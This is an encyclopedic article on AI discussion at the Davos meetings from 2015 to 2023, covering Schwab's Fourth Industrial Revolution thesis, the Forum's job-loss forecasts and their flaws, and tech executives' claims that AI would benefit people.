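# Artificial intelligence at the Davos annual meetings, 2015 to 2023

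## The Davos meetings and the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Swiss foundation that brings together company executives, politicians, academics and others, most visibly at an annual meeting in the mountain resort of Davos, normally in January. Klaus Schwab, a business professor at the University of Geneva, founded it in 1971 as the European Management Forum, and it took its present name in 1987. The first meeting drew 444 participants and lasted two weeks, according to the Forum's *15 things you need to know about Davos 2015* (2015). Most of the Forum's money comes from about 1,000 member companies.

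Between January 2015 and January 2023, people at the Davos meetings talked about artificial intelligence (AI) in three main ways. Some warned that automation threatened work, some described AI as a tool that would help people if well managed, and some feared that advanced AI or autonomous weapons could escape human control. Much of this discussion used the label "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which Schwab supplied for the 2016 meeting and which grouped AI with robotics, biotechnology and much else.

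### Who attends, and what the meetings leave on record

In *What is the theme of Davos 2016?*, Chantanayingyong (2015), the Forum's head of media, announced over 2,500 participants and over 250 sessions, more than 100 of them webcast live. By January the programme had grown to over 300 sessions, and the World Economic Forum (2016) was expecting more than 1,500 business leaders, nearly 300 public figures and over 40 heads of state and government. Business leaders therefore made up about six in ten of the expected participants, so a view common "in Davos" is mostly a view common among executives of large companies. Academics are much scarcer. The Economist counted 183 at the 2014 meeting, compared with 1,595 people from business. In its overview of the 2016 meeting, the World Economic Forum limited attendance to invited members of its own communities, such as the heads of partner companies,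 politicians from the G20 countries, technology start-ups chosen by the Forum and a group of under-30s.

Some kinds of session reveal more about attendees' opinions than others. Televised panels leave the best record, because anyone can check the exact words. On 20 January 2016, for example, the Forum and the broadcaster Al Jazeera held an hour-long debate on whether the Fourth Industrial Revolution was failing the middle class, and the video is on the page for the World Economic Forum's *The Promise of Progress* (2016). But the speakers knew that employees, shareholders and voters might be watching, and a chief executive who expected to cut thousands of jobs had good reason not to mention it.

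About two thirds of the 2016 sessions had no live webcast. The only record of a small discussion session is usually a written summary, a journalist's notes or someone's later recollection. People may well speak more freely in these sessions, but someone else chooses which remarks to keep. The Forum also plans private meetings around the theme, and these are known only through what participants decide to tell. A candid remark that a reporter hears in a hotel corridor may be closer to what executives believed than anything said on stage, but there is no way of knowing how many of them shared it. The public record is good evidence of what leaders were willing to say about AI, but weaker evidence of what they expected to happen.

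### The meetings from 2015 to 2023

| Year | Date | Theme | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 21–24 January | The New Global Context | In person |
| 2016 | 20–23 January | Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution | In person |
| 2017 | 17–20 January | Responsive and Responsible Leadership | In person |
| 2018 | 23–26 January | Creating a Shared Future in a Fractured World | In person |
| 2019 | 22–25 January | Globalization 4.0 (with a subtitle on the Fourth Industrial Revolution) | In person |
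| 2020 | 21–24 January | Stakeholders for a Cohesive and Sustainable World | In person |
| 2021 | 25–29 January | A Crucial Year to Rebuild Trust | Online replacement |
| 2022 | 22–26 May | History at a Turning Point | In person |
| 2023 | 16–20 January | Cooperation in a Fragmented World | In person |

The pandemic disrupted the usual January meeting twice. For 2021, the World Economic Forum planned an online week in January and an in-person meeting in Singapore in May (*Special Annual Meeting 2021 to Take Place in Singapore in May*, 2020). It postponed the Singapore meeting to August and then cancelled it. The online week went ahead, and the Forum's *World Leaders to Meet During Davos Agenda in a Crucial Year* (2021) listed more than 1,500 leaders from over 70 countries. Technology stayed on the programme. IISD, a sustainable development institute, listed one of the five days as devoted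 to "harnessing the technologies of the Fourth Industrial Revolution".

A year later, the Omicron variant of the coronavirus forced another delay, a month before delegates were due (Reuters, in Euronews, *Omicron uncertainty prompts WEF to delay Davos summit to mid-2022*, 2021). The Forum held online "State of the World" sessions in January instead, according to its statement in eTrade for all's *World Economic Forum's Annual Meeting 2022 Deferred*. The meeting was moved to 22 to 26 May, at first with the theme "Working Together, Restoring Trust" (Modern Diplomacy, *World Economic Forum Annual Meeting rescheduled to 22-26 May*, 2022). After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Forum settled on "History at a Turning Point" (World Economic Forum, 2022).

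Davos therefore had no in-person meeting for 28 months. Early in that gap, in June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT descends. The January meeting resumed in 2023 and opened less than seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT, which participants discussed.

### What AI could do in 2015 and 2016

The early panels had narrow AI in mind. In February 2015, a month after that year's meeting, Google's London laboratory DeepMind described in the journal Nature a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games using only the screen image and the score, without being given the rules. The program tried moves and kept what raised the score. On 29 of the games, it reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score. But it had to learn each game separately, and it failed almost completely at games where the reward came only after a long series of steps.

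Self-driving cars were also impressive but limited. Schwab (2016), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, dated Google's first fully autonomous car to 2010 and thought such vehicles "could soon become a widespread reality on the road". In 2016 they were test vehicles, normally with a trained person ready to take the wheel. His other examples were Apple's voice assistant Siri and IBM's Watson, which he believed could help recommend cancer treatments within minutes. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. No system in 2016 could write a usable essay on request or hold an open-ended conversation, so speakers who predicted that AI would do these things were extrapolating.

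### Schwab's thesis

Schwab first made the case for a fourth industrial revolution in an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2015. General Electric reprinted it the next month as *The 4th Industrial Revolution* (2016). His book, which had more dates and examples, came out on 15 January 2016, five days before the meeting opened. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), tied the book directly to the meeting's theme.

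In the book, the first industrial revolution runs from about 1760 to about 1840, when steam engines and railways brought in mechanical production. The second, from the late 19th century into the early 20th, introduced mass production, made possible by electricity and the assembly line. The third began in the 1960s with semiconductors and mainframe computers, followed by personal computers and the internet. Schwab dates the fourth from the turn of this century and characterizes it by a mobile internet that reaches almost everywhere, small and cheap sensors, and AI with machine learning, in which software improves from data instead of following hand-written rules.

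Schwab gave three reasons for counting this as a separate revolution. The first was speed. He argued that change had become exponential because each new technology helps to produce the next, and he pointed out that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, while the internet spread worldwide in under ten. The second was scope, with many technologies advancing at once and combining across the physical, digital and biological worlds, as when engineers use 3D printing and gene editing together to make living tissue. The third was the effect on whole systems, as he expected entire ways of producing, managing and governing to change within and across countries.

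He expected large gains. Consumers had already benefited. They could order a cab or watch a film from a phone, and storing a gigabyte of data for a year cost under three cents, down from more than $10,000. He expected producers to benefit next from cheaper transport, communication and trade, which the essay calls a "supply-side miracle".

Inequality was Schwab's greatest social worry. He argued that as machines become cheaper, companies substitute them for labour, and income moves from workers to people who own capital or invent things. Digital platforms add to this because the largest tend to dominate their markets. Schwab compared Detroit's three biggest companies in 1990 with Silicon Valley's three biggest in 2014. Both groups had revenues of roughly $250 billion, but the Detroit companies were worth $36 billion and employed 1.2 million people, while the Silicon Valley companies were worth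 $1.09 trillion and employed 137,000. Some of that gap exists because car makers and technology firms are different businesses, but the comparison does show how much wealth a company could create with few employees by 2014.

AI has a modest place in Schwab's book. The opening list includes it alongside robotics, the internet of things (everyday objects that exchange data over networks), autonomous vehicles, 3D printing, nanotechnology, biotechnology, materials science, energy storage and quantum computing. When Schwab sorts the main technologies into physical, digital and biological groups, he doesn't give AI its own heading but mentions it as a component of robots and vehicles. Two of the 23 "shifts" in his appendix have AI in the title, the same number as blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin. He saw the greatest difficulties for social norms and regulation in biology, where gene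 editing raised the prospect of designer babies.

The idea is also broader than Germany's "Industry 4.0", though people often confuse the two. That term dates from the Hannover trade fair of 2011 and refers to "smart factories", where machines and computer systems coordinate production and can tailor goods to each customer. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Philbeck and Davis (2019), two members of the Forum's staff, treated Industry 4.0 as the manufacturing component of Schwab's idea, which also covers politics, social life and human identity.

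### A fourth revolution, or more of the third?

Schwab knew that some academics regarded these developments as part of the third revolution, and he cited their speed, scope and systems impact as reasons to count a fourth. The American writer Jeremy Rifkin (2016) disagreed in *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires With Its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme*, arguing that digital technology turns sounds, images, physical processes and even biological systems into information, which networks can then recombine. Digitisation by its nature blurs the lines between the physical, digital and biological, and had been doing so for decades. The speed, scope and systems impact also result from digitisation, through the collapsing cost of computing. They were not new in kind either. The first industrial revolution turned largely agricultural societies into industrial ones in under four decades, and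 it is still counted as a single revolution.

Rifkin held that a revolution requires new forms of communication, energy and transport to emerge and converge, as the telegraph, coal and the railway did in the 19th century. By that standard, the third revolution was still incomplete. Rifkin was not neutral, having written a book called *The Third Industrial Revolution*, but the objection does not depend on his test.

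Rifkin has the stronger historical case. Schwab never states how much faster or wider change must become before a new revolution begins. His best evidence of speed is the spread of the internet, which he assigns to the third revolution, and he accepts that gene sequencing depended on progress in computing. *The World Economic Forum Is Wrong*, a 2016 article in Slate, added that exponential growth is not unusual, since anything that grows at a constant percentage rate grows exponentially. The label was not new either. Albert Carr used "fourth industrial revolution" to describe modern communications in 1940, and later writers applied it to atomic energy, electronics, computers and the information age.

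The education researcher Ian Moll applied the objection to AI in particular. In *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*, Moll (2023) traced AI research to the 1950s, the first artificial neural network able to learn patterns to 1957 and the first digitally programmed industrial robot to 1961. He concluded that these technologies had evolved gradually out of the third revolution. This history is right, but it proves less than he supposed, because an old technology can have its largest effects late. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines decades before 1760, and ChatGPT is also a neural network.

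Economists raised a different doubt, that productivity should have been rising quickly if a revolution was under way. By Schwab's own figures, annual growth in American labour productivity fell from 2.6% in 2000–2007 to 1.3% in 2007–2014. He replied that official statistics miss the value of free digital services and that the main gains had yet to arrive. In *Revolution Evolution* (2016), a review of the book in Finance & Development, Andrew Berg of the International Monetary Fund noted that Schwab based the second point on what his Forum contacts told him about their struggles to reorganise. The hypothesis that the main gains would come later is reasonable, but no productivity figure of the time could have refuted it.

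By 2019 the Forum's own staff were defending the term on more practical grounds. Philbeck and Davis described the new technologies as a layer resting on digital foundations, conceded that the concept was "not especially academic", and called it a tool for thinking and for collective action. Moll was suspicious of that use, and in an earlier article, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: A New Ideology*, had treated the idea as a frame that serves the interests of economic elites. The term's breadth is also a practical problem, because a forecast about "the Fourth Industrial Revolution" covers AI, blockchain and 3D printing together and is hard to score later as a forecast about AI.

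### How the 2016 meeting received it

The theme changed what people talked about. A year earlier, the programme in the World Economic Forum's *45th Annual Meeting to Convene under Theme "The New Global Context"* (2015) had a strand on the future of technology but did not mention artificial intelligence. In its report on the 2016 meeting, the World Economic Forum (2016) wrote that technology had moved "from a supporting role to the spotlight". Slow growth, the refugee crisis and the Paris climate agreement were also prominent topics.

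Parker and Thomson (2016), writing for the Forum in *Recap of Davos 2016*, reported that most participants accepted that a new revolution was coming, but offered no poll or count. The people they quoted argued about its consequences rather than the history. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, spoke of "uncharted territory". Satya Nadella of Microsoft was hopeful but accepted that there would be victims. The US vice-president, Joe Biden, thought the changes good on balance but asked how the warehouse worker and the salesman would make a living once they were no longer needed. People were already discussing job losses because the Forum had just forecast that five million jobs would be lost by 2020. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not share this concern, and called the idea that robots would take people's jobs "the biggest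 misconception I've heard here at Davos".

AI specialists also attended, some of them to warn about weapons and loss of control. In *Fourth Industrial Revolution main theme at #WEF16 World Economic Forum*, a short report for the robotics site Robohub, Perlongo (2016) listed the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the speakers. Perlongo was struck by how much of the talk concerned human values and why technology might make people more human.

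The business press mostly accepted that the revolution was happening. Fortune's *The New Industrial Revolution* (2016) warned that companies could not keep up, since business decision-making had, if anything, slowed down. *Should Davos delegates live in fear of the fourth industrial revolution*, an academic commentary in The Conversation, expressed some skepticism about the "branding and the hype" but recognized that major technological change was under way. The article in Slate, the most critical of the three, accused Schwab and his colleagues of overlooking researchers who had worked on the ethics and governance of new technologies for decades. It also suggested that Davos was alarmed partly because white-collar jobs were at risk this time as well.

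## Whether automation would destroy more jobs than it created

The forecast of five million lost jobs came from the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016), published two days before the 2016 meeting opened. In the first half of 2015, the Forum had asked personnel chiefs and other senior executives at large employers how they expected jobs in their industries to change by 2020. It approached 2,450 companies, and 371 replied, with more than 13 million employees in total. The results covered 13 countries, including the United States, China, India and Germany, and two regional groups, in South-East Asia and the Gulf. The Forum estimated from the answers that these economies would lose 7.1 million jobs by 2020 and gain about 2 million, a net loss of 5.1 million.

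### How the Forum arrived at five million

The executives did not supply those totals. They estimated growth or decline for particular occupations, and the Forum averaged their answers into a rate for each broad "job family". It then multiplied the rate by the number of people working in that family. Office and administrative jobs employed 96.9 million people and had a rate of minus 4.91%:

96.9 million × 0.0491 = 4.76 million jobs lost

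That is two thirds of all the losses. A decline of 1.63% among the 98.7 million manufacturing and production workers accounted for another 1.6 million. Computing and mathematical jobs grew fastest, at 3.21%, but only 12.6 million people held them, so they added 405,000. Women stood to lose more than five jobs for each one they gained, and men about three, because few women worked in the growing technical occupations.

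The 15 economies had 1.86 billion workers, so a net loss of 5.1 million jobs is less than 0.3%. But the Forum had no comparable occupational figures for China's 770 million workers. The Forum's job families add up to about 1.08 billion people, so the calculation leaves out China, and the loss is nearly 0.5% of the workers it includes. The Forum also published gains or losses for only 12 of its 19 job families. The other seven, which include farming, hospitality and transport, employed more than half of the 1.08 billion. The forecast therefore had no number for drivers, although self-driving cars were a favourite example of the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

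The Forum's growth rates, as labelled, also don't match its published job losses. The Forum describes them in an endnote as compound growth rates for 2015 to 2020, and in the appendix on method it refers to a compound annual rate. If office employment fell by 4.91% every year, about 22% of the jobs, or 21.6 million, would be gone after five years. The Forum applied the rate only once to calculate the losses, so either 4.91% is a five-year total with a misleading label, or the published losses are several times too small.

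The Forum warned that its findings applied mainly to large firms, and it hoped to be "roughly right rather than precisely wrong". Despite this warning, the calculation depends on a clerk in a small family business having the same prospects as a clerk at a multinational.

### Robots in the headlines

News organisations mostly reported the forecast as a story about robots. Bloomberg's *Rise of the Robots Will Eliminate More Than 5 Million Jobs* (Ward, 2016) attributed all the losses to technological change. The Register's *Robots. Machine learnin', 3D-printin' AI robots* (2016) reported that all 7.1 million jobs would go "to the machines". Two headlines, IBTimes UK's *More than 5 million people will lose their jobs to robots* and Dawn's *Robots to make 5m jobless by 2020*, also equated lost jobs with people out of work, although Dawn's article correctly referred to wider changes in the labour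 market. Fortune's *Will Robots Steal Your Job?* (Zaleski, 2016) described a survey of 1.9 billion workers, confusing the workforce of the 15 economies with the survey's respondents, which were 371 companies.

When the World Economic Forum asked executives which trends would matter most to their industries, 44% chose flexible working and only 7% chose AI. They expected AI to eliminate some jobs in education, law and finance, but the Forum concluded that they did not think it would advance far enough by 2020 to affect employment more widely. They expected robotics to create jobs on balance, partly because companies would need engineers to build and run automated production. They considered geopolitical instability a greater threat to employment than any technology. They did blame technology for the loss of office jobs, mainly the mobile internet, cloud computing and data analysis, so the journalists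 were right that software threatened clerks but wrong to attribute the whole loss to robots and AI.

The World Economic Forum encouraged the misreading. Its press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), put the number in the headline and began with AI and robotics. Much further down, Saadia Zahidi, who led the Forum's work on employment, explained that the disruption would involve "much more than simply automation". The release also noted that executives expected more jobs to appear than disappear in five of the 15 economies, including the United States, where they expected 1.37 jobs to be gained for each one lost.

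### Basic income or retraining

The economists on stage in 2016 were less worried about the number of jobs than about who would benefit. MIT IDE's *Humans, Machines and the Digital Economy Spark Davos Debates* (2016) reported that Brynjolfsson did not expect machines to make people redundant yet, and that he pointed out that many robots "can't walk up stairs or pick up a dime". His colleague and co-author Andrew McAfee stressed that digital technology was not benefiting everyone equally and that countries were adapting their schools poorly.

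Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate at the London School of Economics, spoke at a televised session, the World Economic Forum's *A World without Work?* (2016). According to the transcript in BIEN's *Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel economist, argues for UBI at a debate* (2016), he argued that the economic pie was growing but the market alone would not give everyone a share. He said governments would have to redistribute, and he favoured a universal minimum income as one way to do it, provided it did not remove the incentive to take low-paid work.

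A year later, the World Economic Forum devoted a session to the idea, *A Basic Income for All* (2017). In the World Economic Forum's *As jobs disappear, it’s time to seriously consider a basic income* (2017), Guy Standing, a long-time campaigner for the policy, argued on grounds of fairness that everyone, from the banker to the school janitor, contributes to society's wealth and so deserves part of it. The philosopher Michael Sandel objected that people now saw basic income as compensation for obsolete skills. He thought it would be "corrosive" for society to pay people to accept that it no longer needed their contribution. This is a strong objection to the way the policy was usually presented in Davos, as a remedy for automation, but it does not really answer Standing, whose argument would hold even if automation destroyed no jobs. Philip Jennings, head of the service workers' federation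 UNI Global Union, said only that basic income was worth discussing.

Executives preferred to talk about retraining. In Reuters' *Davos Elites Are Increasingly Stressed About Robots Taking Your Job* (2017), Nadella said people might have to change careers, and David Taylor of Procter & Gamble warned that the problem of displaced workers would grow if companies did not take responsibility for it. Jonas Prising, head of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ruled out banning automation and pointed to Denmark and Italy, where policy focused on keeping workers employable.

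Business Insider reported on a 2019 panel that included the union leader Christy Hoffman, who had succeeded Jennings, Guy Ryder of the International Labour Organization and the chairman of the accounting firm KPMG. All three supported training throughout working life and agreed that responsibility should not fall on the worker alone.

The World Economic Forum's *Who Pays for the Reskilling Revolution?* (2019), which came out the same week, estimated that 1.4 million American workers were likely to lose their jobs over the next decade. Companies could profitably retrain only 25% of them, or 45% if they worked together, and most of the cost would fall on government. In the survey behind the Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), just over half of companies planned to retrain only employees in key roles, and only a third planned to retrain workers whose jobs were in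 danger.

The World Economic Forum responded with a campaign to provide better jobs, education and skills to a billion people by 2030, a target set in *The Reskilling Revolution* (2020). The Forum's *Reskilling Revolution* reported that, as of January 2025, the programmes were set to reach more than 716 million people. This figure counts the people whom partner organisations expect to reach and does not measure how many displaced workers found another job.

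### What executives said in private

Kevin Roose, a columnist for The New York Times, spent a week among executives at the 2019 meeting. In his column, which ZNetwork reposted, he described executives who expressed concern for workers during panel discussions but were privately racing to automate, "with little regard for the impact on workers". Mohit Joshi, the president of the technology and consulting firm Infosys, told him that companies used to aim for staff cuts of 5 to 10% but were now asking, "Why can’t we do it with 1 percent of the people we have?"

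Joshi spoke on the record but did not name the companies he described, and Infosys made money by helping companies automate. A manager who asks such a question has not decided to dismiss 99% of the staff. Roose did not count how many executives talked this way, and several refused to tell him how much they had saved by automating. His column is good evidence that some of them were more eager to cut staff than they admitted on stage, but it does not show how many jobs were lost.

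The intention to automate was partly public. In the Forum's survey four months earlier, nearly half of the companies had expected automation to shrink their full-time workforce by 2022. Ben Pring of the technology services firm Cognizant told Roose that profit-minded executives "absolutely want to automate as much as they can", and Cognizant republished the remark on its website in *Ben Pring Provides Commentary on Automation in the Workplace* (2019).

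Executives defended themselves by saying that their competitors would automate if they did not. Brynjolfsson accepted that automation would happen but told Roose that firms could choose whether to use it to create shared prosperity or to concentrate wealth further. Competition limits that choice, since a firm with much higher costs than its rivals may not survive, but firms can still make decisions about retraining and who receives the savings. Accenture, for example, claimed in 2017 to have automated 17,000 back-office jobs without layoffs by training the employees for other work.

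### The forecast turns positive

The 2016 edition, the first in a series, predicted a net loss of jobs, and the second predicted a large net gain. Later editions have switched to a net loss and then back to a net gain.

| Edition | Forecast to | Economies | Jobs displaced | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 2020 | 15 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million |
| September 2018 | 2022 | 20 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
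| October 2020 | 2025 | 26 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
| May 2023 | 2027 | 45 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |
| January 2025 | 2030 | 55 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million |

The World Economic Forum's projected net change in jobs went from a loss of 5.1 million in its 2016 report to a gain of 58 million in 2018. The Forum attributed the improvement to companies' better understanding of the opportunities in new technology, but it had also changed its method. In 2018 the surveyed companies, with more than 15 million employees, expected to cut 984,000 jobs and add 1.74 million. The Forum multiplied both figures by about 76 to represent everyone working for large firms outside agriculture in the 20 economies. In 2016 it had applied its rates to whole national workforces, including small firms, and had counted only the net change within each job family. These differences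 could explain most of the improvement, so it is poor evidence that executives had become more optimistic. The projected number of displaced jobs also rose tenfold.

The net gain of 12 million jobs in the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) is harder to follow. Companies expected declining roles to shrink from 15.4% of their workforce to 9%, a fall of 6.4 percentage points, and emerging roles to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%, a rise of 5.7 points. If the workforce stays the same size, more jobs disappear than appear, so the net gain must depend on something else, such as a growing workforce. In addition, 43% of the companies expected technology to reduce their staff, while 34% expected it to increase them.

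### Employment before the pandemic

The 2016 forecast was wrong as a prediction of falling employment. Germany and Japan are better tests of it than the United States, because the Forum listed both among the countries heading for a net loss, while executives had expected a net gain in the United States. According to national statistics, employment rose between 2015 and 2019 from about 43 million to 45 million in Germany and from about 64 million to 67 million in Japan. Together they added roughly as many jobs as the Forum had expected all 15 economies to lose. The predicted sharp fall in office work was also slow to arrive. In the United States, office and administrative employment stayed near 22 million from 2015 to 2018, although its share of all jobs slipped.

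The Forum could reply that it was estimating the effect of particular disruptions, and that ordinary economic growth added jobs at the same time. That may be true, but then no employment statistic could have confirmed or refuted the 5.1 million estimate. Employment figures for 2020 don't help, because the pandemic led American employers to cut more than 20 million jobs in April alone.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

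Ten years after the first forecast, Brynjolfsson returned to Davos with evidence that AI might be reducing employment among young workers. On 21 January 2026, while moderating a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026), he described his recent study of American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 26 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software and call-centre work, employment had fallen by about 13% compared with the period before large language models. In newer data, the fall was about 16%. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline, so the overall effect was small.

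Prising, who was also on the panel, suspected an ordinary downturn, in which companies stop hiring beginners first. Brynjolfsson answered that the decline was larger in more exposed occupations, while employment had grown in the least exposed, such as home health care. A general slump would not easily produce that pattern. He conceded that the evidence was only correlational, since nobody had assigned some workers to AI and kept others away from it.

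Ravi Kumar, the head of Cognizant, reported that his company had hired more school graduates in the past year than ever before. He said AI had raised the productivity of the less skilled half of its workforce by 36% and of the other half by 17%. One company's hiring does not outweigh payroll data from many employers, but it supports Brynjolfsson's view that the outcome depends on how firms use the technology. In Brynjolfsson's study, employment had also grown where people used AI to augment their work instead of automating it, though these users were a minority.

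Laura Tyson, a Berkeley economist, asked why companies would choose augmentation. She argued that a company has every incentive to replace workers when labour is a large part of its costs and the work is easy to automate. This is the main weakness in Brynjolfsson's argument about choice, because the workers with the least bargaining power are often the cheapest to replace. Tyson did not expect permanent mass unemployment, which she said no earlier technology had caused. But she warned that the shift to new kinds of work could take 40 years, and that owners of capital had taken most of the gains from the digital revolution. Elizabeth Shuler, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, wanted workers to have a say while the technology was still in development.

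## The executives' case that AI would help people

On 20 January 2016, Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's second most senior executive, told a Davos panel that technology might create more jobs than it destroyed. Two days earlier, the Forum had forecast a net loss of five million jobs. Sandberg wanted "the triumph of hope over fear", International Business Times (2016) reported. Over the next seven years, technology executives expanded on her argument at Davos. They added ethical principles in 2017 and a call for regulation in 2020, but still argued that AI would do more good than harm.

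### The optimists of 2016

Nadella made a more careful argument on the same panel. According to the World Economic Forum's *As Technology Changes the World, the Challenge Is to Reap Dividends* (2016), he expected higher productivity to drive growth and produce a surplus. He thought society would have to spend money on educating people for new jobs instead of worrying about the old ones. He also asked whether the surplus would reach all countries, industries and income groups. The day before, Microsoft had pledged $1 billion of cloud computing over three years to organisations working for "the public good".

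Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, was also hopeful. He thought technology could improve the lives of even the poorest people once they had access to it, though he expected losers as well as winners. Axel Weber, the chairman of the bank UBS, was less confident and warned that inequality would grow within and between countries, between young and old, and between rich and poor.

Nadella's argument holds for total output, since a more productive economy can afford to compensate and retrain the people it displaces. Whether it does is a political decision. The Forum estimated in 2019 that governments would bear most of the cost of retraining.

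### Augmentation as a principle

By January 2017 the meeting was "abuzz with talk about artificial intelligence", according to *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin* (Kuo, 2017). Brin, a co-founder of Google, admitted to Schwab that he had not believed in AI until recently, even though some of the world's best AI researchers worked for him. While running the company's experimental division, he had paid little attention to its Google Brain project and had brushed off Jeff Dean, one of the lead researchers.

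On 17 January, Nadella joined a panel with Ginni Rometty, the head of IBM, and Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. Their question was how industry leaders could design principles and technical standards into products that benefit society as a whole, according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The panel agreed that technology must "augment, not replace, human capability and opportunity", according to the Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017).

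Rometty also presented three principles for IBM, which a technical blog post reproduced in full (*IBM's Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era*). The first principle, purpose, was that IBM would design its AI to extend human ability and that the systems should stay under human control. The second was transparency. IBM would disclose when and why it used AI, the main sources of data and expertise behind a system, and how it trained the system. Clients would also keep ownership of their business models and intellectual property. The third was that IBM would help students and workers learn the skills to work with AI.

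Transparency was the most concrete of these promises, because an outsider could check whether IBM had disclosed its data sources. The promise to augment people was much harder to check. Suppose an insurer has ten claims handlers and buys software that lets each of them do twice the work. The software augments every handler, but if the number of claims stays the same, the insurer needs only five. IBM's principle covered how it designed the software, but the insurer would decide how many people to employ. Nobody on the panel proposed a limit on job cuts, and IBM named no outside body to check its conduct.

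Rometty argued that new technology had always created new kinds of work. She expected many "new collar" jobs, such as cloud computing technician, which people could learn through vocational training without a traditional degree. In May 2023 her successor, Arvind Krishna, said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of IBM's roughly 26,000 back-office jobs within five years. IBM kept hiring in other areas, but it was planning to replace some of its own workers after promising that AI would augment people. Kevin Roose's account of private conversations at the 2019 meeting suggests that some companies buying AI had similar plans.

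Ito described face-recognition software that failed to recognise dark faces, which he blamed on a lack of diversity among the engineers. Such a system might well augment the police officer or border guard who uses it while harming the people it misidentifies, so the principle protected users better than it protected everyone else. Nadella named two more questions that the panel had not settled: who is responsible when an algorithm that no human wrote makes a decision, and whether people would share the gains fairly. Still, he said that "we actually need AI" because global growth was weak.

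Rometty also played down fears of superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in most fields. She assured the audience that people could always "pull the plug", according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017). The computer scientist Stuart Russell did not think it would be so simple. IBM also predicted in its principles that AI would not realistically attain "independent agency". That prediction now looks wrong, as IBM sells AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision.

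### More profound than electricity or fire

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, made the best-known claim about AI at any of these meetings. On 24 January 2018 he told Schwab on stage that AI was probably the most important thing humanity had ever worked on, and that he thought of it as "something more profound than electricity or fire". He ranked AI above both, though many people remember him as having likened it to fire.

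Pichai had used the line a few days earlier at a town hall in San Francisco. When the journalist Kara Swisher objected that fire was "pretty good", he answered that "it kills people, too", according to Vator. People had learned to use fire while limiting its damage, and he thought they would have to do the same with AI.

Pichai repeated the comparison in Davos on 22 January 2020. BNN Bloomberg's *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) placed the remark in "an interview", but the wording matches the conversation with Schwab that the technology site Verdict reported the same day, so the two are probably one event. He called AI "one of the most profound things" humanity was working on, which is slightly weaker than his opening claim in 2018, but he still put it above fire and electricity. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* (Prakash,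 2023) reported that he used the comparison again on American television in April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

Sundar Pichai's main reason for thinking AI would help people was economic. In 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai on Google being a global, but local company* (2018), he argued that many of the world's problems come from limited resources, which make one person's gain another's loss. He said AI could ease those limits, for example by making clean energy cheap and improving education. He also drew on his childhood in India, where his family waited five years for a telephone that changed their lives.

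By 2020 Pichai had more specific examples. A Google model could help doctors find breast cancer in mammograms, and others produced quick local forecasts of rain. Each of these systems did one job, and a collection of such tools would not obviously be more important than electricity. Pichai was betting that AI would become far more general, and he gave no date or measure for testing his comparison. The comparison looks much more plausible now than it did in 2018, but it concerned only AI's importance, and a hugely important technology can still do great harm, as his own example of fire suggests.

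Pichai did discuss harms. In 2020 he said that facial recognition could find missing people, but that governments could also use it for mass surveillance. He worried about biased systems and deepfakes, which are fake but realistic images, audio or video. In 2018 he urged countries to "demilitarize AI" and wanted an international framework modelled on the Paris climate agreement (CNN's *Google CEO*). Google was already working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The public learned of this in March 2018, thousands of employees protested, and Google promised not to renew the contract.

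Pichai also thought inaction was dangerous. *This is the biggest risk we face with AI* (Harris, 2020) quoted him as saying that the biggest risk "may be failing to work on it", because AI could affect billions of people. This is probably the optimists' best argument. If a program finds tumours that doctors miss, people die in every year of delay, and those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody blames them on missing software. But the argument supports building medical AI and does little to justify face recognition in public squares. Pichai's critics were asking who would control AI and which uses to forbid, and few of them wanted all work on it to stop.

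### What governments and the Forum proposed in 2018 and 2019

Political leaders were already discussing rules. In *PM's speech at Davos 2018*, the British prime minister, Theresa May (2018), called for international standards that would, among other things, stop algorithms from repeating their developers' biases. She announced that a new British Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would work on this with other countries. She was toughest on social media companies, telling them to remove terrorist content automatically and saying that her government was considering their legal liability. Her language on AI was much gentler, and she spoke of its "safe, ethical and innovative deployment". CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risks, welcomed the speech.

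May also said that Britain would join the Forum's new council on AI. At the January 2019 meeting, the Forum named the council's members, including May, ministers from Canada and South Africa, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (Pandaily's *World Economic Forum Establishes "A.I. Council"*). The council first met in San Francisco in May 2019, 16 months after her speech, alongside five other councils on subjects such as self-driving vehicles and blockchain. Its co-chairs were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google in China. IBM and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, also had seats (VentureBeat).

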